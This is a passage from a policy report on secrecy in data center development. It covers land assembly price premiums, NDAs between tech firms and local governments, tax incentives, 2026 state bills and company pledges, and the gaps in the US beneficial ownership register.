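Economists have measured how much extra buyers pay for land that they then combine with other parcels. In a market without obstacles, two small lots should together cost about as much as one lot of twice the size. If the combined lot were worth more, developers would keep buying and joining small lots until the gap shrank to ordinary costs such as paperwork. A large and lasting gap suggests that something is making lots hard to combine.

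*From Today's City to Tomorrow's City* (Brooks and Lutz, 2016) looked for this gap in Los Angeles. It compared the prices of lots that buyers combined with others and lots where buyers only tore down the building. In both cases, the buyer was mostly paying for land. The combined lots sold for 15–40% more. *Hold out in land assembly for residential development* (Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts, 2021) attributes this wide range to the use of two methods. Comparing similar lots gives a premium of 34–42%, while comparing repeated sales of the same lot gives 15–21%. The lower range is probably safer to use, because a lot's permanent advantages are already reflected in its earlier sale price.

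Brooks and Lutz also found that developers paid more per square foot for small lots within an assembly. This is consistent with owners holding out, because the owner of a small lot can ask for a high price without adding much to the total cost. But zoning could also explain part of the overall premium. If zoning rules make large buildings scarce, a site that can take one is worth more even when no owner holds out.

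In Seattle, Cunningham (2013) found an 18% premium after allowing for differences between lots, buildings and neighborhoods. The premium was smaller for parcels that made up a larger share of the finished site. There was also some evidence that owners near the middle of the site were paid more than owners at the edge, whose land a developer could more easily design around.

The study most relevant to data centers, by Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts, used construction permits, land records and sales covering about 35,000 parcels intended for apartment buildings in Flanders, Belgium. Developed parcels in assembly projects, which combine several plots, sold for about 17% more than similar parcels in single-plot projects, and the last developed parcel the buyer acquired cost around 9% more on top of that. Undeveloped parcels had no premium.

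The lack of a premium on undeveloped plots is a problem for the land-price argument, because many data centers are built on farmland. One explanation is that undeveloped plots tend to be in places with plenty of alternatives, so no single owner has much leverage. But this can't fully explain the result, because undeveloped plots had no premium even when they were part of the same project as developed ones. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts leave the question open. The result may also not apply to data centers. An apartment builder can often use another field, but a company that needs hundreds of megawatts has to find one near a suitable power line, and there are fewer of those.

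These studies compare assembled land with other land, and none measured what happens when sellers learn the buyer's name. Some of the buyers presumably hid their identities too. Cunningham notes that developers may use straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for someone else. If hiding works, the measured premiums understate what a buyer who hid nothing would have paid.

The closest thing to a test of how a known buyer affects land prices comes from Boone County, Indiana. A state agency, the Indiana Economic Development Corporation, began buying farmland there in late 2021 for an industrial district and announced the project in 2022. *State-Led Land Acquisition and Farmland Prices* (Kunwar, Fiechter and colleagues, 2026) compared farmland sales in Boone County with sales in neighboring counties and the rest of Indiana. Prices in Boone and its neighbors had followed similar trends before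 the announcement. Afterward, Boone's prices rose by roughly 40% relative to the comparison counties. Prices in the neighboring counties rose by about 7%, but that effect faded and the statistical evidence for it is weak.

Sellers in Boone County knew that the buyer was backed by state money and was paying well above farm prices. They also knew that an industrial district was coming, which would have raised prices whoever was buying. Kunwar and colleagues think both affected prices, but they can't separate the two effects with their data.

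### What secrecy saves on land

People in the industry think land costs more when the seller knows the buyer's identity. Neila Wilson, who manages data center engineering at Visa, told a conference that once a seller knows who the buyer is, "the price goes up exponentially", according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*.

Quartz cites an industry website's figures for central Ohio, where farmland that used to cost $30,000 an acre now costs more than $150,000 when rezoned for data centers. Paying an extra $120,000 an acre would add $60 million to the price of a 500-acre site. For comparison, Amazon is investing $12 billion in data center campuses in Louisiana, according to *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, Noël's critique of NDAs for the advocacy group Public Citizen. The extra $60 million is 0.5% of that investment.

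Even $60 million is probably much too high an estimate of the cost of disclosing a company's name, because the Ohio figures include the effect of rezoning. Permission to build a data center makes land worth more to any data center builder, so an anonymous LLC would have to pay more for it too. If publicity raised the $30,000 price by 40%, as in Boone County, the extra cost would be $6 million, or $2.7 million using Cunningham's 18%.

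Secrecy doesn't get companies land at farm prices. In Mason County, the buyer told landowners almost nothing but still offered Timothy Grosser $40,000 an acre and the Huddlestons $60,000. A buyer who uses an NDA and wants 250 acres is fairly obviously not a farmer, so landowners can work out that it is a rich company without knowing which one.

Some of the secrecy in private land deals is more about hiding prices than names. Gustafson, of the organization CAC, told Ambrook, which reports on farming, that many sellers sign NDAs because companies don't want them to know that the next project might be paying double. Grosser, for example, could have used the Huddlestons' figure to ask for more without knowing the buyer's name.

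Some owners won't sell at any price, and secrecy does little to change that. Ida Huddleston, 82, turned down about $60,000 an acre for her 71 acres outside Maysville, and she and her daughter refused $26 million in all, according to Fortune (2026). NBC News reported that the Huddlestons had signed a contract, which may cover different parcels or belong to another stage of the same dispute. In either case, the company had not told them its name, and they ended up not wanting to sell.

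Whether this saving justifies secrecy depends on what secrecy costs. At 6% a year, the interest on $12 billion is $60 million a month. An early delay costs less, because a company won't have borrowed the whole amount before construction starts, but it wouldn't take many months of delay to cost more than the saving on land. Secrecy does seem to cause delays. GeekWire reported that Microsoft dropped plans for a data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected to the project's secrecy and its possible effects on electricity bills. The research group Data Center Watch found that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of data center projects in the United States from May 2024 to March 2025, but nobody has worked out how much of that opposition secrecy caused.

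Land is a larger share of costs for a property developer, which may lease out the site and never pay for the chips. The developer may also hold the land for years before it has a tenant. Savings on land are mostly a transfer from farmers to companies, so secrecy benefits the economy as a whole only when it allows a worthwhile project that landowners holding out would otherwise have stopped.

### Rivals for land and power

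A company that has found a good site doesn't want competitors to find out. According to Quartz, a rival could bid for the same parcel or buy the one next door. This worry can last for years. Quartz cites the consultancy McKinsey as saying that large companies and property developers buy land as much as ten years before they build on it, which McKinsey calls "land banking".

Limited electricity supply gives companies more reason to worry about rivals discovering their sites. If a power line has room for only one very large customer, the first company to secure a connection may shut out the others. A rival that learns where a company is looking also learns something about its plans. According to Bisnow, Google has argued that NDAs protect its overall infrastructure strategy and its building designs.

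This is a better argument than the one about land prices, because a company can't quickly buy a replacement for a lost grid connection. But it only explains why secrecy is good for the company. A farmer with one bidder would be better off with two, and a county might get better terms if it could choose between two projects.

Property developers still looking for a tenant have another reason to keep quiet. In *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026), Stacie McDonald, who helps developers communicate with residents, said developers want to keep potential tenants, financing and engineering plans private while they compare sites. A rival who knew which tenants were interested could offer them a different building.

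One developer's account suggests that openness can also help a company win a site from secretive rivals where opposition is strong. David Tolson, who runs the property developer DBT Data, said his company went to a community that had rejected five earlier projects because the developers wouldn't reveal the end user and other details. DBT promised to show residents detailed plans before filing them, and Tolson says it now has the community's support. He has an obvious interest in this account, and Bisnow, which reported it, doesn't name the community.

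### Localities that bid against each other

When a company negotiates for a data center site, it hides from landowners how much it would pay, and from localities where it would build regardless of what they offer.

Suppose a data center would bring a county $100 million in taxes over its lifetime, and the company already prefers the county because it has a large substation. The county could win the project without offering anything. But its officials don't know how strongly the company prefers their site, or whether the rival site it mentions is a serious option. To be safe, they offer a $40 million tax break, which reduces the county's revenue to $60 million without changing where the data center is built.

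The Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026), a briefing for the data center industry, lists better deals on land and subsidies among the benefits of NDAs and shell companies, along with the ability to play one location off against another. McDonald said that an NDA also keeps nearby towns competing for a project from learning which properties the developer is considering.

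Kansas approved $1.2 billion in subsidies for an electric vehicle battery plant, reportedly Panasonic's, and Oklahoma approved $700 million. Many lawmakers in both states signed NDAs, according to *Ban Secret Deals* (Garofalo and Coghlan, 2022), a report by two advocacy groups that want to outlaw such agreements. Other lawmakers had to vote without knowing the company's name, and some didn't know where in their state the plant would go. In 2020, the city council in Gallatin, Tennessee, approved nearly $20 million in tax breaks for "Project Woolhawk", a Facebook data center. Council members said they didn't know which company would get the money.

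Research suggests that localities often give tax incentives to companies that would have come anyway. American municipalities gave out an estimated $45 billion in incentives in 2015. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 34 studies and found that incentives changed the company's choice of location in between 2% and 25% of cases.

Data centers may be more sensitive to taxes than most businesses because they buy so much equipment. A 6% sales tax on $10 billion of chips would be $600 million, ten times the $60 million in the land calculation. A tax that large would matter to a company choosing between two states with enough power, so Bartik's range, which covers incentives of all kinds, might be too low for chip exemptions. Because the tax is so much larger than the land figure, localities also have far more to lose from secret bargaining than landowners do.

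Evans (2026) reported in *Big tech defends data centers before Ohio lawmakers* that Ohio's sales tax exemption for data centers cost the state $1.6 billion, about 11 times the original projections. At a hearing in June 2026, Microsoft said it would no longer seek property tax abatements. A state senator asked Google, Amazon and Meta to promise the same, and none did. Google's representative cited an Ohio Chamber of Commerce estimate that each dollar of incentives brings in $2.10 of other tax revenue. That estimate is useful only if the data centers wouldn't have come without the incentives, which is disputed.

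Officials who sign NDAs say they have no choice. Susan Bourgeois, Louisiana's economic development secretary, called them "fundamental for economic development" because her state has to compete with others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*. She may well be right about Louisiana, since a state that refuses alone could lose projects. If every state refused, though, companies would still have to build somewhere, and no state would be at a disadvantage for refusing.

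### What companies try to keep out of the records

Companies say that secrecy protects them from competitors. A study of a Texas subsidy program suggests that some of them are also avoiding embarrassment.

The political scientists Nathan Jensen and Calvin Thrall asked Texas for the applications and contracts behind every grant from the Texas Enterprise Fund, which pays companies to bring large investments to the state. Texas lets companies contest records requests that concern them, and Jensen and Thrall studied which companies did so. They reported in ProMarket that 45 of the 164 companies, or 27%, objected. Many argued that disclosure would help their competitors.

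The records also showed 56 amendments to the original deals. As far as Jensen and Thrall knew, the state had announced none of them. Most lowered the number of jobs a company had promised, gave it more time, or changed what counted as a job. One company amended its contract the day before its job figures were due. Another counted its chief executive among the new jobs, which helped it reach the required average wage.

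Companies with amended contracts were 15 to 24 percentage points more likely to object to the request than other companies. Companies that had already repaid grant money for missing their targets were, if anything, less likely to object. Texas publishes those repayments, so these companies had less left to hide. The size of the grant and the number of promised jobs were weak predictors of which companies would object.

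This evidence is only suggestive. The sample is small, some of the estimates lose statistical significance when Jensen and Thrall add other variables, and some lawyers may object to every records request out of habit. The details also complicate the main finding, since only two of the 11 companies that had amended their job targets objected, and only one of the 13 that had pushed back their schedules did. Most of those companies had also repaid money publicly, which fits the explanation but leaves few cases to test it on. The study covers grants that companies had already received, so it can't show why a company hides its name while still choosing a site.

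### Would openness get the public better terms?

Critics of NDAs think disclosure would help localities bargain. Garofalo and Coghlan accept that officials should protect genuine trade secrets, but they want the public to know who is getting a subsidy, when, why and how much, in time to influence the deal. A county that knew it was dealing with Google could look up what Google had paid, promised and delivered elsewhere, and ask other counties what they were offering. Residents could say they would prefer no data center at all, a bargaining position officials can't easily take for them in private.

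Some of the criticism comes from outside the left. *Getting Data Center Policy Right* (Lawson, 2026), testimony from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, called for limits on NDAs in publicly negotiated data center agreements.

But open bidding can make localities offer more. Knowing the company's name can make officials keener to win, and seeing a rival's offer can tempt them to beat it. Amazon's 2017 search for a second headquarters was unusually public, with the company's name known and some of the bids disclosed. Amazon received 238 bids, including a package worth nearly $7 billion from Newark, New Jersey.

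Disclosing the cost of incentives hasn't reliably reduced their use either. *Does Transparency Improve Public Policy?* tested the effect of a 2015 accounting rule that required local governments to report how much revenue they lost through tax breaks. The rule didn't cover other incentives, such as grants, and didn't apply in every state, so the researchers could compare spending that was covered with spending that wasn't. They found no discernible effect on the use of tax incentives. Many of the 651 local officials and 322 heads of finance they surveyed didn't know whether their own government was complying. In the two cities that did reform their incentives because of the new figures, local groups were pushing for reform.

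That result suggests that disclosure alone may not be enough, but it may work better for data centers. The accounting rule revealed the costs after officials had agreed to them, while critics of NDAs want the information before the vote. Data centers also have many organized opponents. In November 2026, at least 14 Ohio municipalities passed bans or restrictions on them, according to Saxena. This opposition gives companies a good reason to hide their identity. Garofalo and Coghlan cite correspondence in which Google confirmed to an official in San Jose, California, that it used NDAs to prevent public relations problems.

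### How long each reason lasts

The industry's reasons for secrecy run out at different times:

| Reason for secrecy | When it runs out |
|---|---|
| Landowners would raise their prices | When the company has fixed prices for all the parcels it needs |
| Rivals would bid for the site | When the company has contracts for the land and power |
| Localities would learn about each other's offers | When the company signs its incentive agreements |
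| Someone could trade shares on the news | When the company announces the project |
| A possible tenant hasn't committed | When the tenant signs a lease |
| Rivals or attackers could exploit the design | Not while the facility is running |

Land prices can stop being a reason for secrecy early in a project. A company with options on every parcel it needs has already fixed its prices, so it has little reason to worry about sellers learning its identity at a zoning hearing. At Little Rock's port, Willowbend had bought most of the site while officials were still refusing to name Google. Google may have been negotiating for the rest, but the price of the land already bought could no longer change. Companies that plan to expand can always say they might need more land, so accepting that as a sufficient reason would let them stay secret indefinitely.

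Competition between localities also stops being a reason for secrecy once a company signs its tax agreement, because the company no longer needs to hide its preferences. But residents who want to influence the agreement need the company's name before then, while secrecy is still worth money to the company. Any disclosure date therefore favors either the company or the taxpayers, and someone has to decide which should have the advantage.

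Securities law gives developers only a limited reason for secrecy. Developers told reporters that NDAs help them avoid "running afoul of insider trading rules", according to Tom's Hardware. The concern is that an official who learns about a listed company's plans before the market does could buy its shares or tip off someone else. That is a reason to stop officials from leaking or trading, but announcing the plans publicly would also remove the problem. The argument doesn't apply to a private company with no traded securities, and it is weak for a site too small to move the share price of a company that builds dozens of them.

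Trade secrets do last, but a company can protect them without hiding that it owns the site. It can keep its cooling system confidential while putting its name on the building permit. Microsoft now takes roughly this approach. In *Putting communities first*, it explains why it is ending NDAs with local governments and says it will still try to protect trade secrets and detailed specifications of its designs and security controls. Security is also the main reason a company might give for objecting to a permanent public register of owners.

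Other companies have since decided they can do without NDAs with governments. At the Ohio hearing in June, Amazon's representative defended them as "an important economic development tool". By October 2 the company had stopped using them for data center projects, according to WSOC-TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026). OpenAI made a similar pledge in November, with an exception for some confidential business information. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) reported that Google also promised more transparency that month, after a television station uncovered NDAs between tech companies and governments in Georgia. The commercial reasons for secrecy probably changed little between June and October, but secrecy became more politically damaging.

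The pledges don't always cover a company's partners. Saxena found that two confidentiality agreements OpenAI's partners signed with a state agency still apply to OpenAI's Wisconsin project. Many property developers have also signed NDAs with their tenants, and according to Bisnow these can prevent them from naming the end user even after the project is public. By then the land price is set and the site has an owner, but the name of the tenant, who decides what chips go into the building, can still be secret.

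## State and local limits on secrecy

State and local governments can limit this secrecy in four main ways. They can ban officials from signing NDAs, make NDAs expire before a public vote, list facts that no NDA may cover, or require permit applications to name the companies involved.

| Rule | What it can reveal | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials may not sign NDAs | Whatever officials know, such as who is buying the land or who will occupy the building | Anyone the officials choose to tell | From the first meeting |
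| NDAs expire before a vote | The same information, plus project documents | The public | 90 days before the vote in Pima County, Arizona |
| Some facts can't be confidential | The listed facts, such as power use and company names | Anyone who requests the records | Once the company applies |
| Applications must name the companies | The property developer, shell companies, operators and financiers | Officials, and the public if the application is open | When the company applies |

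These rules mostly reveal information about the land, the building and its operator, and much less about who owns or uses the chips.

### Banning the agreements

The board of trustees in Big Rapids Township, Michigan, adopted a policy that bars employees and elected officials from signing nondisclosure agreements on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding. The example comes from *Transparency*, a guide for governments by the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter control of the tech industry.

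According to its official synopsis, the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) would bar state agencies, counties and municipalities across the state from signing NDAs that restrict public access to information about a potential or actual data center able to use 100 megawatts or more. Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment. At that ratio, with some power set aside for cooling, a site just under the bill's threshold could hold around 100,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what Abilene has. The bill would therefore cover the biggest AI sites but miss some sizable ones.

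The threshold also means that when a company asks officials to sign, they may not know whether the ban applies. In Anthony Township, for example, Talen Energy wanted signatures before it would even reveal that it was planning a data center. The Big Rapids policy avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the company wants to build.

A ban's reach also depends on how it defines who may not sign. In Beaver Dam, a quasi-public nonprofit, rather than the city, signed the NDA with Meta's shell company. In Orange County, Virginia, an environmental group's lawsuit revealed NDAs that 10 local officials had signed for Amazon's benefit, according to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026). In Georgia, WSB-TV obtained a development agreement with a local water and sewer authority in which even the company's name was blacked out. Lawyers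 could argue about whether a ban that mentions only agencies, counties and municipalities covers any of these signers. Noël recommends a broad definition of "public employee" for this reason, along with fines for officials who sign anyway and a duty to report the NDAs they have already signed.

Even a ban without loopholes only allows officials to talk. The company can still withhold its name from them, as Facebook did from council members in Gallatin, Tennessee. A company that can't count on officials' silence also has a reason to tell them less until it needs their votes. Exemptions in public records laws would remain too, so officials could still refuse a records request from a resident of a county like Mason County.

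### The 2026 state bills

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bans on these NDAs by August 21, 2026, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). Noël counted at least ten states, in a year when legislators introduced more than 300 data center bills in the first six months. Some of the NDA bills cover economic development projects in general. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* lists such bills in New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois, and none of the bills had passed when it was written.

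Delaware's bill was the only one in Miller's count to pass a legislature. It passed the Senate 20–0 on June 11 and the House 37–3 on June 24, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026), which lists it as enrolled, the stage before the governor's decision. In late August, Governor Matt Meyer held a signing ceremony for four bills on data centers, energy use and consumer costs, according to Delaware Public Media's *Slate of energy bills get Governor Meyer's signature* (2026). It is unclear whether the NDA ban was among them or has become law.

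Florida came close to banning NDAs. Governor Ron DeSantis wanted strict transparency rules and the state Senate was willing to pass them, but the House wasn't, according to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that lawmakers removed the NDA ban from Senate Bill 484 after pressure from the business lobby. On May 7, DeSantis signed the bill without the ban (The Capitolist, *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Bryan Avila, plans to take up NDAs again next session and has said they may raise constitutional questions about Floridians' right to public records.

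The Florida law shortens one kind of secrecy. Economic development agencies there can withhold certain information for 12 months about a business considering the state, and the business could previously ask for another 12. The law firm Carlton Fields notes that the new law removes the extension for data centers. Twelve months is still long enough to keep residents out of important decisions. In Beaver Dam, a 12-month period starting when the NDA was signed would have ended in December 2024, after the city council had approved the predevelopment agreement and created the special tax district.

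In Pennsylvania, a bill from State Senator Tracy Pennycuick would ban public agencies from signing NDAs with data center developers. A bill from State Representative Joe Ciresi would leave the agreements legal but give a tax exemption only to data centers that pledge not to use them. Ciresi's bill passed the House 171–31, and in August both were waiting in Senate committees, Huangpu reported. Tying the exemption to the pledge is clever because a company has to give up the tax break to keep its secret. If the exemption is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as a sales tax exemption on chips can be, few companies would choose the NDA. But a company that doesn't need the exemption could still use NDAs.

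Business groups have been the main opponents. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Huangpu that a "blanket prohibition" would be a "slippery slope", since restaurants and big-box retailers use NDAs too. He also repeated the industry's arguments about land prices and rivals. His group has no official position on either Pennsylvania bill, and he suggested limiting how long NDAs last or which topics they cover. In Maryland, a failed bill would have banned NDAs with data center developers and many other types of agreement, according to the Maryland Tech Council (2026), an industry group. Diorio's objection is stronger against a bill that broad than against Delaware's.

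TJ Ciccone of Oracle made a different argument at a Bisnow conference, saying that almost every new data center goes through a public process that exposes all the relevant information, with or without an NDA. That may be true by the end of the process, but critics object to how late the information comes out. Beaver Dam's council voted in public, but the agendas and minutes didn't mention a data center.

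### Pima County's 90-day rule

Pima County, Arizona, adopted an expiry date for secrecy after Project Blue, a $3.6 billion data center campus that Amazon and the developer Beale Infrastructure planned for 290 acres in the Tucson area.

Amazon's cloud business signed an NDA with the county on March 1, 2023. The agreement barred the county from revealing even that the two were talking, unless Amazon agreed in writing or public records law required disclosure. In June 2025, the county supervisors voted 3–2 to sell land for the project. Records later showed that the county had agreed to keep Amazon's involvement confidential for up to five years, Novaknown reported, so the secret could have lasted until 2028.

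According to the AI Now Institute, the revised policy makes all NDAs expire 90 days before a county body votes on or approves a project, and requires full disclosure during that period. If the rule had applied to Project Blue, the county would have had to name Amazon by March 2025, two years after signing the NDA but three months before a vote that one supervisor could have reversed by voting differently.

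The rule still lets a company negotiate privately with landowners and sign purchase options before the 90 days begin, which protects it against most of the price increases it worries about. The land-price argument for secrecy was weak for Project Blue because the seller was the county, which had signed an NDA with Amazon two years earlier.

But an expiry date tied to a vote has no effect if there is no vote. Where zoning already allows data centers, staff may be able to issue the permits themselves. It can also be unclear which votes count. A company could argue that Menomonie's vote to redefine "warehousing" to include data centers didn't count, because it was a general change to an ordinance with no particular project up for approval. According to the AI Now Institute, Tucson has a wider rule that requires all documents about a data center project to be public 90 days before any public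 meeting.

### What the companies have promised

Companies have moved faster than most legislatures to limit secrecy. In March 2026, after five Wisconsin communities had signed NDAs tied to possible data centers, Microsoft became the first company to pledge not to use NDAs with local governments. The pledge doesn't cover private land purchases. A farmer could still get an offer from an unnamed buyer, sign an NDA, and learn much later that the buyer was Microsoft. Local officials could name the company once it came to them, so the public could learn who is behind a project at the permit stage, but not while the company is assembling the land.

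Amazon's promise in October came two days after Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman, opened an inquiry into data center NDAs at Amazon and three other companies. Amazon hasn't said whether it has released governments from agreements they already signed, according to Novaknown, so it's unclear whether Pima County may now talk freely. It also didn't answer when WIRED asked whether the promise covers contractors who negotiate on its behalf.

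OpenAI promised to "largely end" its NDAs with public officials two days after the November midterms, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs*. It also promised to publish how much power and water its US data centers use. The power figures may be more useful for compute governance than the NDA pledge, since OpenAI's involvement in its large sites is usually public already and their computing capacity is harder to determine.

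A company that pledges to stop using NDAs can still use shell companies. Meta, whose shell companies signed the agreements in Beaver Dam and Menomonie, isn't among the four companies whose pledges WSB-TV and Saxena describe. The pledges also don't clearly bind property developers such as Beale, which signed NDAs with officials in two Oklahoma cities. A company can drop a voluntary pledge at any time, although under Ciresi's bill doing so would put its tax exemption at risk.

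### Naming the companies

Ending an NDA doesn't reveal who is behind a data center if officials have dealt only with an LLC. The AI Now Institute wants local governments to require every application to name all the companies involved, including the property developer, shell companies, data center operators and financiers. It also wants state public records laws to say that certain facts in an application can't be trade secrets, including those names, tax breaks, jobs, noise, emissions, and projected and actual energy and water use.

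Both lists are recommendations, but officials who vote on a project can ask for the company's name without waiting for a statute. The AI Now Institute cites Mooresville, North Carolina, where commissioners refused to support a $30 billion data center without knowing which company was behind it. This works only if officials are willing to lose the project. A state law would remove that decision from local officials, and a company couldn't avoid it by moving to the next county.

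Of the items on the list, the energy figures are the most useful for learning about the chips. If a site's expected power use were public from the start, anyone could roughly estimate how much compute the site could hold, but they couldn't tell who would own it.

At Abilene, an application that followed the AI Now Institute's list would have named Crusoe, Blue Owl's funds and JPMorgan Chase alongside Abilene DC 1, LLC, a big improvement on the Texas building records. Oracle should appear too, if "operator" includes the company that runs the computing and not just the one that runs the power and cooling. OpenAI might not appear, because the institute's list for applications doesn't mention end users, and its list for records laws includes "data center operators and/or end users", which an applicant could read as requiring only one of the two.

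The term "end user" is ambiguous. In zoning disputes it usually means the occupant, such as Amazon, but the AI Now Institute uses it for Amazon's customers, such as the data analysis company Palantir. If a law required applicants to name the end user without defining the term, they would probably name the occupant, because that is the one they know.

Some applicants, like the property developer in Limerick Township, have no occupant to name until they get zoning approval. The project could not have gone ahead if the township had required a name before approving it and the companies had required approval before committing. The AI Now Institute accepts that this happens. It tells cities to reject applicants who can't account for the site's projected resource use or who hide the economic terms, but it doesn't tell them to reject every applicant without a tenant. Noël would let a speculative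 builder go ahead, but sets only a vague deadline for disclosing the owner or operator: "as soon as possible".

The certificate of occupancy, which allows people to start using a finished building, might be a firmer deadline for disclosure. A locality could refuse to issue it until the builder names the tenant. The AI Now Institute already wants localities to be able to withdraw the certificate from data centers that break their permit conditions. Disclosure at this stage would come too late for residents who wanted to know the tenant before the zoning vote, but it would create a public record of who moved in.

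A permit still wouldn't record who uses the chips, because it covers a site and a building, and neither has to change when a compute provider signs a new customer. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 after the data center was running, so a list of companies in the original application wouldn't have included it. Even if Amazon had to give a county the names of everyone renting computing power in one of its buildings, the list would be out of date almost immediately. The AI Now Institute doesn't expect permits to solve this problem, and recommends separate laws against harmful uses of AI.

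## Beneficial ownership registers and what they miss

A beneficial ownership register is a government database in which companies in any industry record the people who own or control them. Unlike permit applications, which list the companies behind a data center only if a local government asks for their names, a register doesn't depend on local officials. Congress created one for the United States in 2021, but the Treasury Department has since exempted nearly every company that was supposed to file.

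Congress created the American beneficial ownership register to catch money launderers who hide behind companies. Even before Treasury cut it back, the register was poorly suited to identifying a tech company that buys farmland through an LLC, because the hidden owner is a company rather than a person.

### How the American register works

The Corporate Transparency Act covered corporations, LLCs and similar entities created by filing a document with a state, and foreign companies registered to do business in one. These companies had to report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) required each report to identify the company's beneficial owners and the people who filed the papers to create or register it. A company formed in 2025 or later had 30 days to report.

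An individual was a beneficial owner if they owned or controlled at least 25% of the company or exercised "substantial control" over it. Anyone serving as chief executive, chief financial officer or general counsel met the control test. Because of this test, a company with many small owners still had a beneficial owner to report.

The definition of ownership was broad and included joint venture interests and options to buy a stake in a company, according to *Corporate Transparency Wave* (2024), a guide by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. An option to buy a shell company therefore counted as an ownership interest in it, but an option to buy the company's land probably didn't.

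The report gave each owner's name, date of birth, home address and identity document. FinCEN relied on the threat of civil and criminal penalties to keep companies truthful, and its rule included no step to confirm that the person named was the real owner. Separately, banks have had to identify and verify the owners of many companies that open accounts since 2018, but in February 2026 FinCEN let them stop repeating the check for every new account a company opens.

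FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (2023) limited the register to authorized recipients, so the public couldn't search it. Agencies got access in phases, and the Government Accountability Office found that FinCEN had begun annual audits of four pilot agencies to check how they used the register. A Mason County resident couldn't have used it to find out who was buying the farm across the road, however complete the entries were.

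The Act also exempted 23 kinds of entity. FinCEN officials gave two reasons for the exemptions, according to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026): either Congress thought the government could get the ownership information elsewhere, or the risk of money laundering seemed low. Four of the exemptions matter most for data centers:

- companies that report to the securities regulator, which include listed companies
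- large operating companies, which must have at least 21 full-time employees, a US office and annual gross receipts above $5 million
- subsidiaries that certain exempt companies control or wholly own
- pooled investment vehicles, which are funds that combine money from many investors

Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner noted that an exempt company generally didn't have to file anything to claim its exemption. An investigator who found no entry for a shell company therefore couldn't tell whether the company was exempt or breaking the law.

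### Four companies under the original Act

A shell company wholly owned by a listed company would not have had to file a beneficial ownership report. Balloonist LLC, Meta's subsidiary in Beaver Dam and Menomonie, would have been exempt as long as Meta owned all of it. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta's votes would normally make him a beneficial owner, but Balloonist would not have had to report him.

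An independent front company, like the ones that reportedly acted for Google in Arkansas, would have had to file, because a new LLC with no staff and no exempt parent fits none of the exemptions. If a middleman owns and manages the LLC, the register lists the middleman. It would also list someone at the client only if that person had substantial control over the LLC, and even then it would not name the client. Telling an agent which parcels to buy might amount to substantial control, but the client could argue that it had merely hired a contractor.

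A joint venture with an investment fund is harder to classify. A property developer and a fund might each own half of an LLC that holds one data center, roughly as Crusoe and Blue Owl's funds did at Abilene. The LLC has no employees, so it doesn't qualify as a large operating company. Funds aren't on the list of parents whose subsidiaries are exempt, so the LLC would probably have to file. But a lawyer could argue that the fund's manager, which is usually exempt itself, controls the fund's half, and that the whole venture is therefore exempt.

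If the venture did file, few owners would reach the 25% threshold. A founder with 30% of the developer holds only 15% of the venture, and would need half of the developer to reach 25%. Even then, the venture might list the developer instead of the founder. Wolters Kluwer's *Is a subsidiary of an exempt parent exempt too?* cites FinCEN guidance with the same numbers, under which a venture may report an exempt company in place of the individual who owns half of it. If no owner reached 25%, the register would list only the people who run the venture. Oracle and OpenAI would be missing either way, because a lease and a cloud contract don't make them owners.

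The Act worked best for a small, foreign-controlled company that rents out chips. For example, a Delaware LLC with 12 employees and a 60% investor abroad would have to file a report naming that investor. If it rented out 1,000 chips around the clock at $2 an hour each, it would take in about $17.5 million a year, far above the $5 million threshold for the large operating company exemption. Only its small staff would keep it in the register. When it hired its 21st full-time employee, it could become exempt, no matter who owned it.

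A compute provider formed abroad had to report its beneficial owners only if it registered to do business in a US state. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials have investigated over its Nvidia chips, could have stayed out of the US register by doing business only outside the country.

| Company | Files under the original Act? | Name in the register | Files under the August 2026 rule? |
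|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company's wholly owned shell | No | None | No |
| Independent front company | Yes | Probably the middleman | Not if formed in the US |
| Joint venture with a fund | Probably | The people who run it, and possibly the property developer | Not if formed in the US |
| Small foreign-controlled chip-rental firm | Yes, with up to 20 full-time employees | The foreign owner | Only if formed abroad and registered in a US state |

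### Would fewer exemptions be enough?

Removing the subsidiary exemption would require the hyperscalers' shell companies to file, but their filings wouldn't reliably identify the hyperscalers. No individual owns 25% of Microsoft, so a Microsoft shell would name only an executive or an in-house lawyer, under the control test. That name can be a good clue, as the former Meta lawyer's name on J5 LLC's filing was for Hunterbrook, but an official would still have to trace it to the parent company. Adding a line to the form for the ultimate parent would make this unnecessary.

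The FACT Coalition (2022), an alliance of groups that campaign against illicit finance, asked FinCEN to make companies disclose the whole chain of entities between themselves and each indirect owner. For the joint venture, this would have shown the developer and the fund as well as any individual behind them. It would not have covered wholly owned shells, which didn't file.

A register can name companies, as the one in Washington, D.C., does. According to GAO, the city accepts legal entities as beneficial owners, while the federal rule recognized only individuals, and the city sets its ownership threshold at 10%. Officials there and in New York and California told GAO that they had proposed or adopted ownership reporting mainly for transparency and to identify problem landlords. A county has a similar problem when it tries to learn which company is behind an LLC.

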